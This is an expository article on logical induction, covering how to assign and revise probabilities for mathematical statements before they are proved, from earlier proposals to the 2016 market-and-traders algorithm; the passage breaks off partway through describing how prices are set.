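# Logical induction: revising beliefs about mathematical statements before they are proved

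## Uncertainty about statements that could be settled by proof

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and for updating those probabilities as proofs arrive. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in California, introduced the method in *Logical Induction* (2016), along with an algorithm that carries it out. The subject draws on mathematical logic, the study of what follows from given axioms, and probability theory, the study of how confident to be under uncertainty, which are harder to combine than one might expect.

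If someone tosses a coin and covers it, you cannot work out by thinking whether it shows heads; you have to look. You probably do not know whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7 either, but the definition of pi already fixes the digit, and anyone with a little computer time can work it out. Garrabrant and colleagues call the first kind of uncertainty empirical and the second logical. A single question can involve both. If you know which program a computer runs, you may still be unsure of its output because you did not see the input, or because you have not worked out what the program does with it.

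Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement whose truth follows from what one already accepts but which one has not yet worked out. Mathematicians face it all the time and assign probabilities to such statements. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the 10^100th digit of pi, which nobody has the resources to compute. Most people would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10, although nothing about the digit is random and nobody has even proved that the ten digits occur equally often in pi. Yuan's other example is a large number N that no one has yet tried to divide by anything. A reasonable probability that N is prime is 1/ln N, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. Outside pure mathematics, MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of the 2016 work, mentions the claim that a given computer program has a bug.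 Whether that claim is true also follows logically from the program's code and specification.

### Theories, proofs and the sentences they leave open

Logicians make "follows from what one already accepts" precise by using a formal language, which has a fixed stock of symbols and rules for which strings of them count as sentences. Axioms are sentences accepted without proof, and a fixed set of axioms is a theory. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A theorem is the last sentence of a proof. The usual example of a theory is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms govern zero, the step from each whole number to the next, addition, multiplication and the principle of induction (if something holds of zero, and passes from each number to the next, it holds of all). Because one can code computer programs and their runs as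 numbers, the language of Peano arithmetic can also express claims about what programs output, such as the claim about the 87,653rd digit.

Garrabrant and colleagues represent the gradual proving of theorems by a deductive process, which adds theorems to a finite set day by day and never withdraws one. In their standard case, the set for day n holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic provable in at most n characters. A sentence is undecided if the process has so far neither proved it nor refuted it (to refute a sentence is to prove its negation). The digit claim is undecided until the day n is large enough to allow its proof or refutation.

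Other sentences can never be proved or refuted from a given theory, and are called independent of it. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove the arithmetical sentence that expresses its own consistency, and if all its theorems are true, it cannot refute that sentence either. Someone who has waited a thousand days for a proof of the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, cannot tell from the wait alone whether a proof will come tomorrow, will come in a century, or does not exist because the conjecture is independent.

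This uncertainty comes from limited computation, so a theory of it also needs a way to measure computation. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Procedures that exceed this limit typically have step counts that grow like 2^n. At n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2^n is about 10^30. Garrabrant and colleagues count a sequence as efficiently computable if a program can produce its nth member in a number of steps polynomial in n. They chose this boundary largely for mathematical convenience, and a stricter one would give less capable reasoners that run faster.

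### Why ordinary probability has no room for the digit of pi

Under the standard rules of probability, no probability is negative, a certain truth has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible statements holds is the sum of their probabilities. It follows that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. B is true whenever A is, and perhaps in other cases, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), and the last term cannot be negative.

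Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", and suppose that the digit really is a 7. Then B follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so A implies B given those axioms, and B must be at least as probable as A, which has probability 1. If the digit is something else, the same reasoning applies to "the digit is not a 7", so B has probability 0. The rules of probability therefore never allow 1/10, which is the answer a sensible person gives. The example comes from Garrabrant and colleagues, who trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

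The same rules apply beyond digits, so anyone who is certain of the axioms must also be certain of every theorem, including those nobody has proved yet. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* derives it differently. The probabilities of all the possibilities sum to 1, and a logical truth holds in every possibility, so its probability must be 1.

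Weakening the rule about certain truths does not help someone who is certain of the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that some versions of the rule give probability 1 to all logical truths, while others give it only to tautologies, truths such as "it is raining or it is not raining" that hold by the meaning of "or" and "not" alone. But in the set-up of Garrabrant and colleagues, the laws of logic for "all" and "some" are themselves among the axioms, and the only rule of proof is to infer B from A and "if A then B". If both premises have probability 1, so does B. Someone certain of the axioms must therefore give probability 1 to every line of a proof, including the theorem.

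Even a faster computer could not meet the requirement to recognize every logical truth, because no mechanical procedure can determine, for every sentence, whether it is one. The requirement also overlooks that people can know everything an answer depends on without yet knowing the answer. Most people know that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but when a sum contains a dozen or more ones, they have to stop and count.

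The standard rules of probability allow doubt only about sentences that no proof from the axioms could settle. Yuan describes probabilities that obey these rules and give the axioms of arithmetic probability 1 as uncertainty about which model of the axioms is the true one, a model being a structure in which all the axioms hold. Models of Peano arithmetic disagree only about independent sentences, which the axioms neither prove nor disprove. One may therefore give the consistency of Peano arithmetic a probability of 0.9, but a sentence that the axioms prove or disprove must get probability 1 or 0, even if nobody has found the proof yet.

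### Prices, and the bookmaker who knows one more theorem

The best-known reason for keeping the offending rule has to do with betting. Suppose a share pays 1 dollar if a statement is true and nothing if it is false. If you would buy or sell that share at 75 cents, we can read your probability for the statement as 75 per cent. This reading is imperfect, since a person who hates gambling may refuse a bet on something she firmly believes, but it turns a state of mind into a price that can be tested.

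The test goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at your own prices, that together lose you money whatever happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent gives a statement probability 0.75 and its negation 0.30. She will therefore pay 75 dollars for a ticket worth 100 dollars if the statement is true, and 30 dollars for a ticket worth 100 dollars if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays, so she spends 105 dollars, gets back 100, and loses 5 either way. The general theorem is that any prices that break the rules of probability allow a Dutch book. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955, that prices that follow the rules do not allow one, at least for a suitably restricted range of bets. The argument's conclusion is that rational degrees of belief follow the rules of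 probability.

Suppose you price a share in "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" at 10 cents, and a bookmaker has already computed the digit. If it is a 7, he buys the share from you for 10 cents and collects a dollar. If it is not, he sells you the share for 10 cents and keeps the money. He profits in either case, and would do so at any price strictly between 0 and 1 dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the point to the philosopher Ellery Eells, who observed in 1990 that the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that you lack.

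In the betting scenario of *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, the cunning bettor knows the agent's odds but has no information about the world that she lacks, so he may not peek at a covered coin before betting on it. He may use a digit of pi that she doesn't know, though this looks like cheating. The digit is the same however the world turns out, so a loss that depends on it counts as a sure loss.

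This conclusion about the person who says 10 cents is hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent who must post odds on a statement she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. An intermediate price guarantees her a loss, whereas a blind guess of 0 or 1 might be right and cost her nothing. The betting argument therefore favors guessing, even though the intermediate price is reasonable given her evidence. A standard of rationality that prefers the guess seems too strict to me.

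The problem with testing prices by bets is mainly how much the bookmaker is allowed to know. Suppose the reasoner prices thousands of shares, each of which pays $1 if a particular distant digit is a 7, and a tenth of the digits are 7s. If she prices every share at 10 cents, a bookmaker who has computed all the digits gains 18 cents a share on average, while one who hasn't breaks even on average, whichever way he bets. If she prices them at 30 cents, even the bookmaker who hasn't computed the digits can gain about 20 cents a share on average by selling them all. The loss at 30 cents reflects a mistake the reasoner could have avoided, while the loss at 10 cents reflects only a computation she hadn't done. The 2016 definition of a logical inductor uses this difference by allowing only betting strategies that a program can compute in polynomial time.

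### Three things that "revising a belief" can mean

The most familiar kind of belief revision is a change in credence, or degree of confidence in a statement. The standard Bayesian rule is conditioning. Once E is learned, the new probability of X is the old probability of X given E, which is P(X and E) divided by P(E). Conditioning removes the possibilities that E excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest, keeping their ratios the same.

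Conditioning works well for learning from a coin toss but poorly for learning from mathematical reasoning. In 1915 Einstein calculated that his new theory of gravitation entailed a long-known anomaly in the orbit of Mercury, and he became more confident in the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show the difficulty, since he had made no new observation, and a reasoner who already knew all the theory's logical consequences would have learned nothing from the calculation. Yet he was right to become more confident. New data or new reasoning can therefore change a credence, even if the hypotheses and axioms stay the same.

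Giving up an axiom is a bigger change than becoming slightly less sure of a theorem. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege that the axioms on which Frege had built arithmetic led to a contradiction, so Frege had to give up one of them. Conditioning does not allow this, because a statement with probability 1 keeps that probability whatever one learns afterwards. Philosophers have proposed more flexible rules, including one described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that lets the set of certainties shrink as well as grow. It preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the possibilities that remain compatible with that set. But the rule does not determine which certainties to give up. The AGM axioms of belief revision, which come from a separate line of work, are meant to constrain that choice.

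A reasoner may also change the language she uses to state her hypotheses, or at least the range of hypotheses she considers. Aronowitz gives an example in *The Problem of New Theories*. You find pears in the fridge and wonder whether your roommate went shopping or nobody did. Then you notice that the pears have leaves and no stickers, and it occurs to you that your friend Nina, who grows pears, may have visited. Conditioning cannot produce this thought, because it only removes possibilities, and Nina's visit was not among those you were considering.

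One proposal, reverse Bayesianism, is to add the new hypothesis while keeping the ratios among the probabilities of the old ones. If two theories have probabilities in the ratio 1 to 2 and a third is added with the same probability as the first, the first falls from 1/3 to 1/4. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new idea can change the old ratios too. Once you think of farm pears, you may recall that your roommate shops only at a big supermarket, which makes the old hypothesis about her less likely relative to its old alternative. Aronowitz adds that how one should respond to a new theory may depend on where it came from, a question that Bayesians usually leave outside the theory of rationality.

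The pear example obscures a distinction between two kinds of new hypothesis in a formal setting. A hypothesis that nobody has thought of may still be a sentence in the existing language, as most unproved conjectures about whole numbers are sentences of Peano arithmetic before anyone writes them down. Considering such a hypothesis takes attention but no new vocabulary. A hypothesis about something the existing symbols cannot express requires a different language.

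Logical induction was designed to handle changes in credence that come from thinking. It is less clear whether such a reasoner can also re-examine its axioms and language, or whether it only adjusts its confidence within a framework that someone chose for it beforehand. It assigns probabilities to every sentence of the language, including independent sentences and sentences about those same probabilities, so much of what would ordinarily be called an assumption also has a probability.

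## 1950 to early 2016: earlier rules for believing before proof

I. J. Good, who described the problem of logical omniscience in 1950, also proposed a weaker set of rules for reasoners with limited time. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a different set in 1967. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the general idea as relaxing the rule that B must be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B, so that it applies only once the reasoner has proved the implication. Until then, she may be certain of the axioms and unsure of a theorem.

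The statistician Leonard Savage, also writing in 1967, wanted an extension of probability theory that accounts for the effort of thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues also trace to him the requirement that a reasoner with no better information should give a claim a probability equal to the frequency with which similar claims are true. For a distant digit of pi, each possible value would get a probability of 10 per cent.

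The logician Haim Gaifman gave the relaxed rule a more definite form in 2004. Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* reports that Gaifman assigned probabilities only to a finite set of sentences and required them to respect only those proofs whose every line is in the set. Gaifman's example was Marin Mersenne, who wrongly believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime. Together with Mersenne's other beliefs about multiplication, this belief implies that 0 = 1. If the set leaves out the lines of the proof that 0 = 1, Gaifman's rule does not count holding these beliefs together as a mistake.

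These proposals allow doubt but don't specify how much. Under the relaxed rule, a reasoner who has not yet noticed that a program cannot output both 0 and 1 on the same input may give each output a probability of 90 per cent. She may also be 99 per cent sure, for no reason, that some distant digit of pi is a 9, until she computes it.

### Coherent probabilities and random theories

Gaifman's 1964 work concerned a reasoner with unlimited time. An assignment of probabilities is coherent if it follows the standard rules and gives every theorem of a given theory probability 1. Gaifman showed that every coherent assignment is a weighted mixture of complete consistent extensions of the theory. For each sentence the theory can neither prove nor disprove, such an extension adds either the sentence or its negation, without producing a contradiction. The probability of a sentence is the total weight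 of the extensions that contain it.

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes a coherent assignment of probabilities as what a reasoner could reach after thinking forever. No program can compute one, because no program can separate all the theorems of arithmetic, which must have probability 1, from all the refutable sentences, which must have probability 0. At best, a program can output a new probability for each sentence every day so that the probabilities converge to a coherent assignment.

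Demski built a coherent assignment of this kind in 2012, along with a program that approaches it. His process endlessly draws random sentences from a simple grammar that favors short ones, and keeps each sentence that doesn't contradict those already kept. The kept sentences form a random theory, and a sentence's probability is its chance of appearing in such a theory. The process can start from the axioms of arithmetic, so that every random theory contains them.

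The process eventually draws every provable sentence and keeps it, because a provable sentence contradicts nothing already kept. Provable sentences therefore have probability 1. The process never keeps a refutable sentence. If A implies B and the process has kept A, it can no longer keep anything that contradicts B, so it will eventually keep B too. B is therefore at least as probable as A.

Nobody can run this process exactly, because no general method can confirm that a set of sentences is consistent. To estimate the probability of A, Demski's approximation builds a random theory one sentence at a time. After each addition, it searches for a contradiction for a limited time t and drops the new sentence if it finds one. The run ends when the theory contains either A or its negation. The program then increases t by one and starts again. Its estimate is the share of runs that ended with A.

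Suppose that A is refutable, but the search discovers this only from the 10,000th run onwards. If half of the earlier runs ended with A and no later run does, the estimate falls from 50 per cent to 0.5 per cent by the millionth run. In general, undetected contradictions become rarer as t grows while consistent theories do not, so the estimate converges to the right value.

Until the search has run long enough to find a proof, a theorem is treated like an independent sentence. Its probability depends on how well it fits the evidence, given the connections the search can find in the time allowed. A general claim tends to become more probable when many of its cases have turned out true, although Demski could not make this precise without further assumptions.

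Even with unlimited time, however, the probability of a true general claim may not reach 1. For example, the consistency of Peano arithmetic amounts to the claim that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction. If this claim is true, the axioms prove it for each individual number, but Gödel showed that they cannot prove the claim itself. Its negation is therefore consistent with the axioms, and the random process has a fixed chance of drawing the negation early. Once added, the negation stays, no matter how many individual cases the process adds later.

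### Certainty about general claims, and what it costs

Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) wanted a reasoner to be able to confirm general claims. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, they adopted Gaifman's condition that the probability of "every x has the property" is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n cases all have it. A reasoner who becomes certain of every case then becomes certain of the claim.

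They combined this with a principle they credit to Antoine Augustin Cournot, that whatever is possible should have a probability above zero. The principle matters for learning because conditioning can never raise a probability of zero. But its strongest form conflicts with Gaifman's condition. For example, one sentence joins a few basic axioms of arithmetic to the claim that some number encodes a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this sentence has a model, so the strong principle requires its probability to be positive. But the axioms refute every individual case, so Gaifman's condition requires its probability to be zero.

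Hutter and his co-authors therefore kept a weaker version of Cournot's principle. They proved that some probabilities satisfy both this version and Gaifman's condition, and gave an explicit construction. They also showed how to extend probabilities for a few sentences to all the others by choosing the assignment that differs least from a given initial one. Since their probabilities are coherent, every theorem has probability 1 from the start. Describing beliefs before a proof would require a program that approaches these probabilities in stages, and no such program exists.

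That follows from a theorem that Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved at a MIRI workshop in July 2013. The theorem concerns Π1 and Π2 statements. In a Π1 statement, a finite computation can check each case, as in Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A Π2 statement has the form "for every x there is a y", as in the twin prime conjecture that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), which announced the write-up, if a reasoner satisfies some plausible coherence properties and becomes certain in the limit of every true Π1 statement, she must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π2 statements.

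A sentence that refers to itself shows how this can happen when a program computes the probabilities. Claims about those probabilities are then claims of arithmetic, so Gödel's methods yield a sentence Z equivalent to "for every k there is a day after day k on which Z has a probability below 1/k". Suppose Z is false. Then for some k, the probability of Z is at least 1/k on every day after day k. For that k, this is a true Π1 statement, so its probability goes to 1. But the statement implies that Z is false, so the probability of Z goes to 0, which contradicts the statement. Z is therefore true, so for every k its probability is below 1/k on some day after day k. If the probability of Z converges, it must converge to 0.

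No method can have all four of these properties: a program that approaches the probabilities, certainty about true general claims, a positive probability for everything not refuted, and at least a weak form of coherence. Hutter and his co-authors gave up the program. Demski gave up certainty about general claims in his 2012 construction, and Garrabrant and colleagues did the same for the logical inductor. This seems to be the smallest loss of the four, because the lasting doubt affects only independent claims. If a general claim has a proof, its probability still goes to 1.

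### The Benford test

A reasoner can satisfy any of these conditions on the limit and still guess badly on every day before a proof. In 2015, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues proposed a test of these earlier guesses in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*. It uses the sequence 3↑ⁿ3, which grows extremely fast. The first member is 3³ = 27, and the second is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. The third is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes, and nobody is ever likely to know its first digit.

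All these numbers are powers of 3. Benford's law gives the frequencies of first digits in many naturally occurring sets of numbers, and mathematicians have proved that the powers of 3 follow it. The share of them that begin with a 1 is log₁₀(2), or about 30.1 per cent. The reasonable probability that 3↑³3 begins with a 1 is therefore about 0.301, even though its first digit is already fixed. A program passes the Benford test if it works within a set time limit and its probability for "3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 1" approaches log₁₀(2) as n grows. The test assumes that the sequence 3↑ⁿ3 also follows Benford's law, which is likely but unproved. Any other sequence that follows the law and grows fast enough could be used instead.

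This test takes the limit over a sequence of different sentences, whereas the earlier work took it over the days for a single sentence. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain why this difference matters in the conference version. If a question belongs to a class in which 25 per cent of the answers have been "true", a quick answer should be close to 0.25. Requiring each answer to eventually reach 0 or 1 does not ensure this.

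A programmer could pass the test by writing the number 0.30103 into the program. The authors therefore generalized it to every sequence of provable or refutable sentences that looks like the tosses of a biased coin. Let p be the bias, and take any program of K bits that quickly picks out some of the sentences. If r is the share of provable sentences among the first m that it picks, then the sequence is an "irreducible pattern" with probability p when, for some constant c and all such programs,

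|r − p| < c · K · √(log log m) / √m.

The last factor is about 0.015 for m = 10,000 and about 0.0016 for m = 1,000,000, so the permitted deviation shrinks as the sample grows. Genuine coin tosses would meet the condition with probability 1. If a sequence meets the condition, no short, fast program can find a part of it where a probability other than p would do better in the long run.

To assign a probability to a sentence, the algorithm finds a simply described class that contains it and counts how often the class's already settled members were provable. It also looks for subclasses with a significantly different frequency. For example, if claims about the even-numbered members of a sequence were true twice as often as claims about the rest, the frequency for the whole sequence would be a poor guide to a claim about an even-numbered member. The algorithm provably gives the correct limiting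 probability for every irreducible pattern.

They did not try to satisfy the rules of probability in the limit. Their result does cover provable sentences indirectly. As more double negations are added in front of a provable sentence, the probabilities of the resulting sentences approach 1. For an independent sentence, it is unclear whether the corresponding probabilities converge. They left open whether any program could both pass the generalized test and converge to a coherent assignment.

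### Inductive coherence

By the spring of 2016, researchers at MIRI were working on logical relations and statistical frequencies separately, as the title of MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* indicates. *Inductive Coherence* dealt with logical relations. Suppose that a program f, given a number n, outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever. Before she can run f on n, a good reasoner should see that "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" can't both be true, and give them probabilities that sum to at most 1.

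The definition considers efficiently computable sequences of sentences and the probability that the nth sentence has on day n. It has three conditions:

- The probability of a contradiction goes to 0.
- If each sentence in a sequence provably implies the next, the probability of the nth sentence on day n converges.
- If exactly one of the nth sentences of three sequences is provably true, for every n, their probabilities on day n approach a sum of 1.

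Most of the consequences come from the third condition. Grouping the nth theorem of an efficiently computable sequence with two contradictions gives three sentences, exactly one of which is true. The probabilities of the contradictions go to 0, so the probability of the nth theorem on day n must go to 1. This holds even if the shortest proofs grow faster than exponentially, in which case the reasoner becomes confident of the theorems long before she could read their proofs. Coherence in the limit also follows, because a sequence that repeats one sentence forever is efficiently computable.

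The paper meets the definition with a modified version of Demski's random process. It draws random programs that print sentences, rather than single sentences, and accepts or rejects each program's whole output. If it drew sentences one at a time, a long theorem would have little chance of appearing by day n. A program that prints a sequence of theorems has the same chance in every draw, and accepting it accepts all its theorems at once. The number of draws doubles each day, so such a program is eventually almost certain to be among them.

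The definition limits the day by which the reasoner must notice a pattern, but not the computing time she spends that day, which can be exponential or worse. It also does not cover statistical patterns. Its authors saw no reason to expect an inductively coherent program to give 10 per cent to the claim that the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7. The modified process may also have trouble with empirical questions. *A problem with the modified Demski prior* argues, in a proof sketch with an admitted gap, that the process lacks the good properties of Solomonoff induction, an idealized method for predicting any computable sequence of observations.

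### Why late answers mislead a learner that keeps score

A common machine learning method for predicting from statistical patterns is to use a collection of forecasting rules, called experts, and rely most on those with the best record. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) showed in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* that this method can fail when answers take longer and longer to arrive, as they do for increasingly large computations.

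Their example uses fair coins. The learner predicts the first coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and so on, and sees how each coin landed only after making all the predictions about it. One expert always gives heads a probability of 1/2, which is the best possible forecast. Another, a "gambler", always gives heads a probability of 1. The penalty is the squared error, so the first expert loses 1/4 on each prediction, while the gambler loses nothing if the coin shows heads and 1 if it shows tails. The totals for one possible run of results are as follows.

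| Coin | Predictions | Result | Total penalty, always 1/2 | Total penalty, always heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | tails | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | tails | 2.75 | 11 |
| 3 | 100 | tails | 27.75 | 111 |
| 4 | 1,000 | heads | 277.75 | 111 |
| 5 | 10,000 | tails | 2,777.75 | 10,111 |

After four coins the gambler has the better record, despite being wrong about three of them. The latest coin accounts for about nine-tenths of all predictions so far, so one lucky guess outweighs all earlier losses. A second gambler who always says tails takes the lead whenever the latest coin shows tails. A learner that follows the best total score therefore keeps switching between the two gamblers and never settles on 1/2.

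A similar problem could arise without coins, because many predictions about a large simulation may depend on one chaotic part of it. An expert who makes a lucky guess about that part is then right on all of them. Giving later predictions less weight solves the problem for these coins, but fails if the number of predictions per coin grows even faster, for instance as 10^(10^k) for the kth coin.

The authors' algorithm, EvOp (short for "eventually optimal"), compares two experts only on a subset of their predictions, each made after the answer to the previous one in the subset has arrived. In the example, that leaves one prediction for each coin. Over 20 coins, the honest expert loses 5 points and a gambler loses 10 on average, and the difference keeps growing. The authors proved that if some expert makes the best possible predictions, EvOp's predictions converge to them.

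This takes a very long time, since 20 coins in the example already require more than 10^19 predictions. The proof also assumes that an optimal expert is available, and the authors did not know how to converge on the best of several imperfect ones. The proof applies to outcomes produced by chance. Extending it to digits of pi would require defining what it means for a fixed sequence to look random to every fast expert, and the authors knew of no satisfactory definition. They also had no reason to think that EvOp would give a claim and its negation probabilities that sum to about 1.

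### What a reasoner could still believe about an uncomputed digit

Suppose a reasoner uses Demski's approximation for every sentence except claims of the form "the nth digit of pi is d", which she gives probability 0 until she has computed the digit. Her probabilities converge to Demski's, so they are coherent in the limit. Yet before computing a digit, she is certain that it is none of the ten possible digits. A cruder reasoner, who gives every sentence probability 0 until she has a proof, also ends up right about everything the theory can prove or refute. In the limit, her probabilities are incoherent only on independent sentences, because such a sentence and its negation both stay at 0.

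Inductive coherence rules out the first reasoner's beliefs. On day n, the ten probabilities for digit number 10^n must sum to nearly 1 when n is large. But nobody had shown that each must be near 1/10, rather than almost all of the probability going to the digit 7. The algorithm for the Benford test does give about 1/10 to each if the digits form irreducible patterns, but its probabilities are not guaranteed to respect logical relations in general. In April 2016, *Inductive Coherence* stated that it was not yet clear how to reconcile the two approaches.

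## September 2016: how the market sets and revises its prices

In September 2016, five months after *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues published an algorithm that handles logical relations and statistical patterns together. They listed 17 properties proposed for a good reasoner under logical uncertainty and designed the algorithm around two of them. The first is that a program can carry it out, and the second is that no efficient betting strategy can take unlimited money from it at limited risk. They then proved that ten of the other properties follow. In 2012, Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock had used a prediction market as a learning algorithm for ordinary events, and the 2016 paper extends the idea to every sentence of a formal language.

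### A market that no efficient trader can beat

A market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Pₙ(A) is the price on day n, a fraction between 0 and 1, of a share that pays 1 dollar if the sentence A is true. The market is like a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day, which the reasoner fills in one column at a time. The definition doesn't require the prices to be sensible, so a spreadsheet with 0.5 in every cell is also a market.

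The deductive process must be computable too. Dₙ is the set of theorems it has released by day n, so D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest picturing it as a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a database. If the basic sentences of arithmetic are numbered, the algorithm receives only items such as "#92305 or #19666 is true" and "#8517 is false", with no indication of what the sentences are about.

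A world W gives every sentence the value 1 (true) or 0 (false). It is plausible on day n if it respects the logical connectives, so that for example

W(not A) = 1 − W(A) and W(A and B) = W(A) × W(B),

and gives the value 1 to every theorem in Dₙ. For two sentences A and B about which the process has released nothing, all four combinations of true and false are plausible. If it then releases "A or B", three are left.

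A plausible world can contradict basic arithmetic. A sentence that begins with "for all" or "there is" counts as a single unit, whatever it contains, so a plausible world may make both "the digit is a 7" and "the digit is an 8" true until the process releases a theorem that excludes this. The standard is weak enough that a program can apply it. For any finite list of sentences, the program can list every combination of true and false and remove those that break the rules for connectives such as "and" and "not" or contradict a released theorem.

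A trader produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy names finitely many sentences and gives, for each of them, a formula for the number of shares to buy, which may depend on all prices up to and including today's. A negative number means selling. The market must accept every order at its listed prices. If sₙ(A) is the number of shares of A that the trader buys on day n, the day's trade is worth

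W(Tₙ) = the sum, over all sentences A in the order, of sₙ(A) × (W(A) − Pₙ(A))

in the world W. For instance, a trader might buy 4 shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sell 3 shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and sell 1 share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. This costs 3.60 − 0.15 − 0.98 = 2.47 dollars. The trade then has these values in dollars:

| | Goldbach's conjecture true | Goldbach's conjecture false |
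|---|---|---|
| "1 + 1 = 2" true | +0.53 | +1.53 |
| "1 + 1 = 2" false | −6.47 | −5.47 |

Once the process has released "1 + 1 = 2", the worlds in the lower row are no longer plausible, so the trader is ahead in every plausible world even though Goldbach's conjecture is still undecided.

A trader's net worth on day n in a world W is the total value of its trades so far, W(T₁) + … + W(Tₙ). The trader exploits the market if its net worth, across every day n and every world plausible on that day, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

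In the paper's first example, the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Suppose the theorem appears on day 10. On day 9, there is still a plausible world in which all nine shares are worthless and the trader has lost $4.50. From day 10, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader is $5 ahead and gains another 50 cents each day. Its net worth never falls below −$4.50 and has no upper limit, so it exploits the market.

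A trader can also exploit the market without buying any sentence that the theory proves. Suppose that "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. A trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 shares of B at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in all. Once the process has released "A or B", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars and the trader is at least 5 dollars ahead. If the market keeps offering these prices, the trader can repeat the purchase without limit. In the simplest case, A is an independent sentence and B is its negation. The theory proves neither, but their prices must still eventually add up to about a dollar.

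The lower bound excludes traders that win only by raising the stakes. Such a trader might buy 10 shares at a low price and sell them at a high one, then do the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. It may profit each time, but before each sale it has lost nearly everything it spent on the latest batch in some plausible world, and these possible losses grow without limit.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

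The criterion is much weaker than the classical ban on Dutch books, because it excludes only unlimited profits. A market could price "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents for a million days, lose half a million dollars to a trader who buys one share a day, and still be a logical inductor if it prices sentences well afterwards. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day.

The forecasting experts in earlier learning algorithms have to predict whether a sentence A is true, but a trader only has to find a mistake in the current prices. Suppose a trader compares the prices of A and "not not A", buys as many shares of the cheaper one as the price difference in dollars, and sells the same number of the other. If A costs 40 cents and "not not A" costs 50, it buys a tenth of a share of A and sells a tenth of a share of "not not A". It keeps 1 cent whether or not A is true,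 because the shares cancel in every plausible world. Many traders that each check one simple pattern can therefore together produce prices that respect all the patterns at once.

### Why orders must change gradually with prices

A trader's orders depend on today's prices, but the algorithm also has to set those prices based on the orders. Suppose a trader buys one share of A if its price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. This trader places an order at every price. Its rule would be profitable at any price if A were equivalent to the claim that A's price today is below 50 cents.

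The definition of a trader therefore requires orders to vary continuously with prices. A strategy may combine prices and rational numbers by addition, multiplication and taking the larger of two values, and may divide by a quantity that is at least 1. These operations can produce a steep slope but not a jump. For example, a trader can order 100 × (0.50 − p) shares, limited to between −1 and 1, where p is the price. This trader buys a whole share at 49 cents or less, sells a whole share at 51 cents or more, and does nothing at 50 cents. In general, if a continuous trader buys at one price and sells at another, it does neither at some price in between.

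In effect, traders can respond to prices only with finite precision. This limits them little in the long run, because a trader can make its response to price steeper every day. Most of the proofs in the paper start from a trader with a sharp rule, such as "buy below 40 cents, sell above 60", and then replace the rule with a continuous approximation.

Garrabrant and colleagues argue that some condition like continuity is necessary for a market to have accurate beliefs about its own prices. They mention other conditions that might work, such as hiding the prices from traders but letting them draw a random truth value for each sentence, where the probability of drawing "true" equals the sentence's price.

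### Finding prices at which the traders gain almost nothing

The algorithm has three parts. MarketMaker sets prices that give a single trader almost no profit, Budgeter limits how much a trader can lose, and TradingFirm combines all efficiently computable traders into one.

MarketMaker receives a trading strategy for day n and the prices of all earlier days. It has to find prices for day n at which the strategy gains at most 2^−n dollars in any world, plausible or not. To show that such prices exist, the paper uses a rule for adjusting a price list:

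new price of A = old price of A + number of shares of A that the trader would buy at the old prices,

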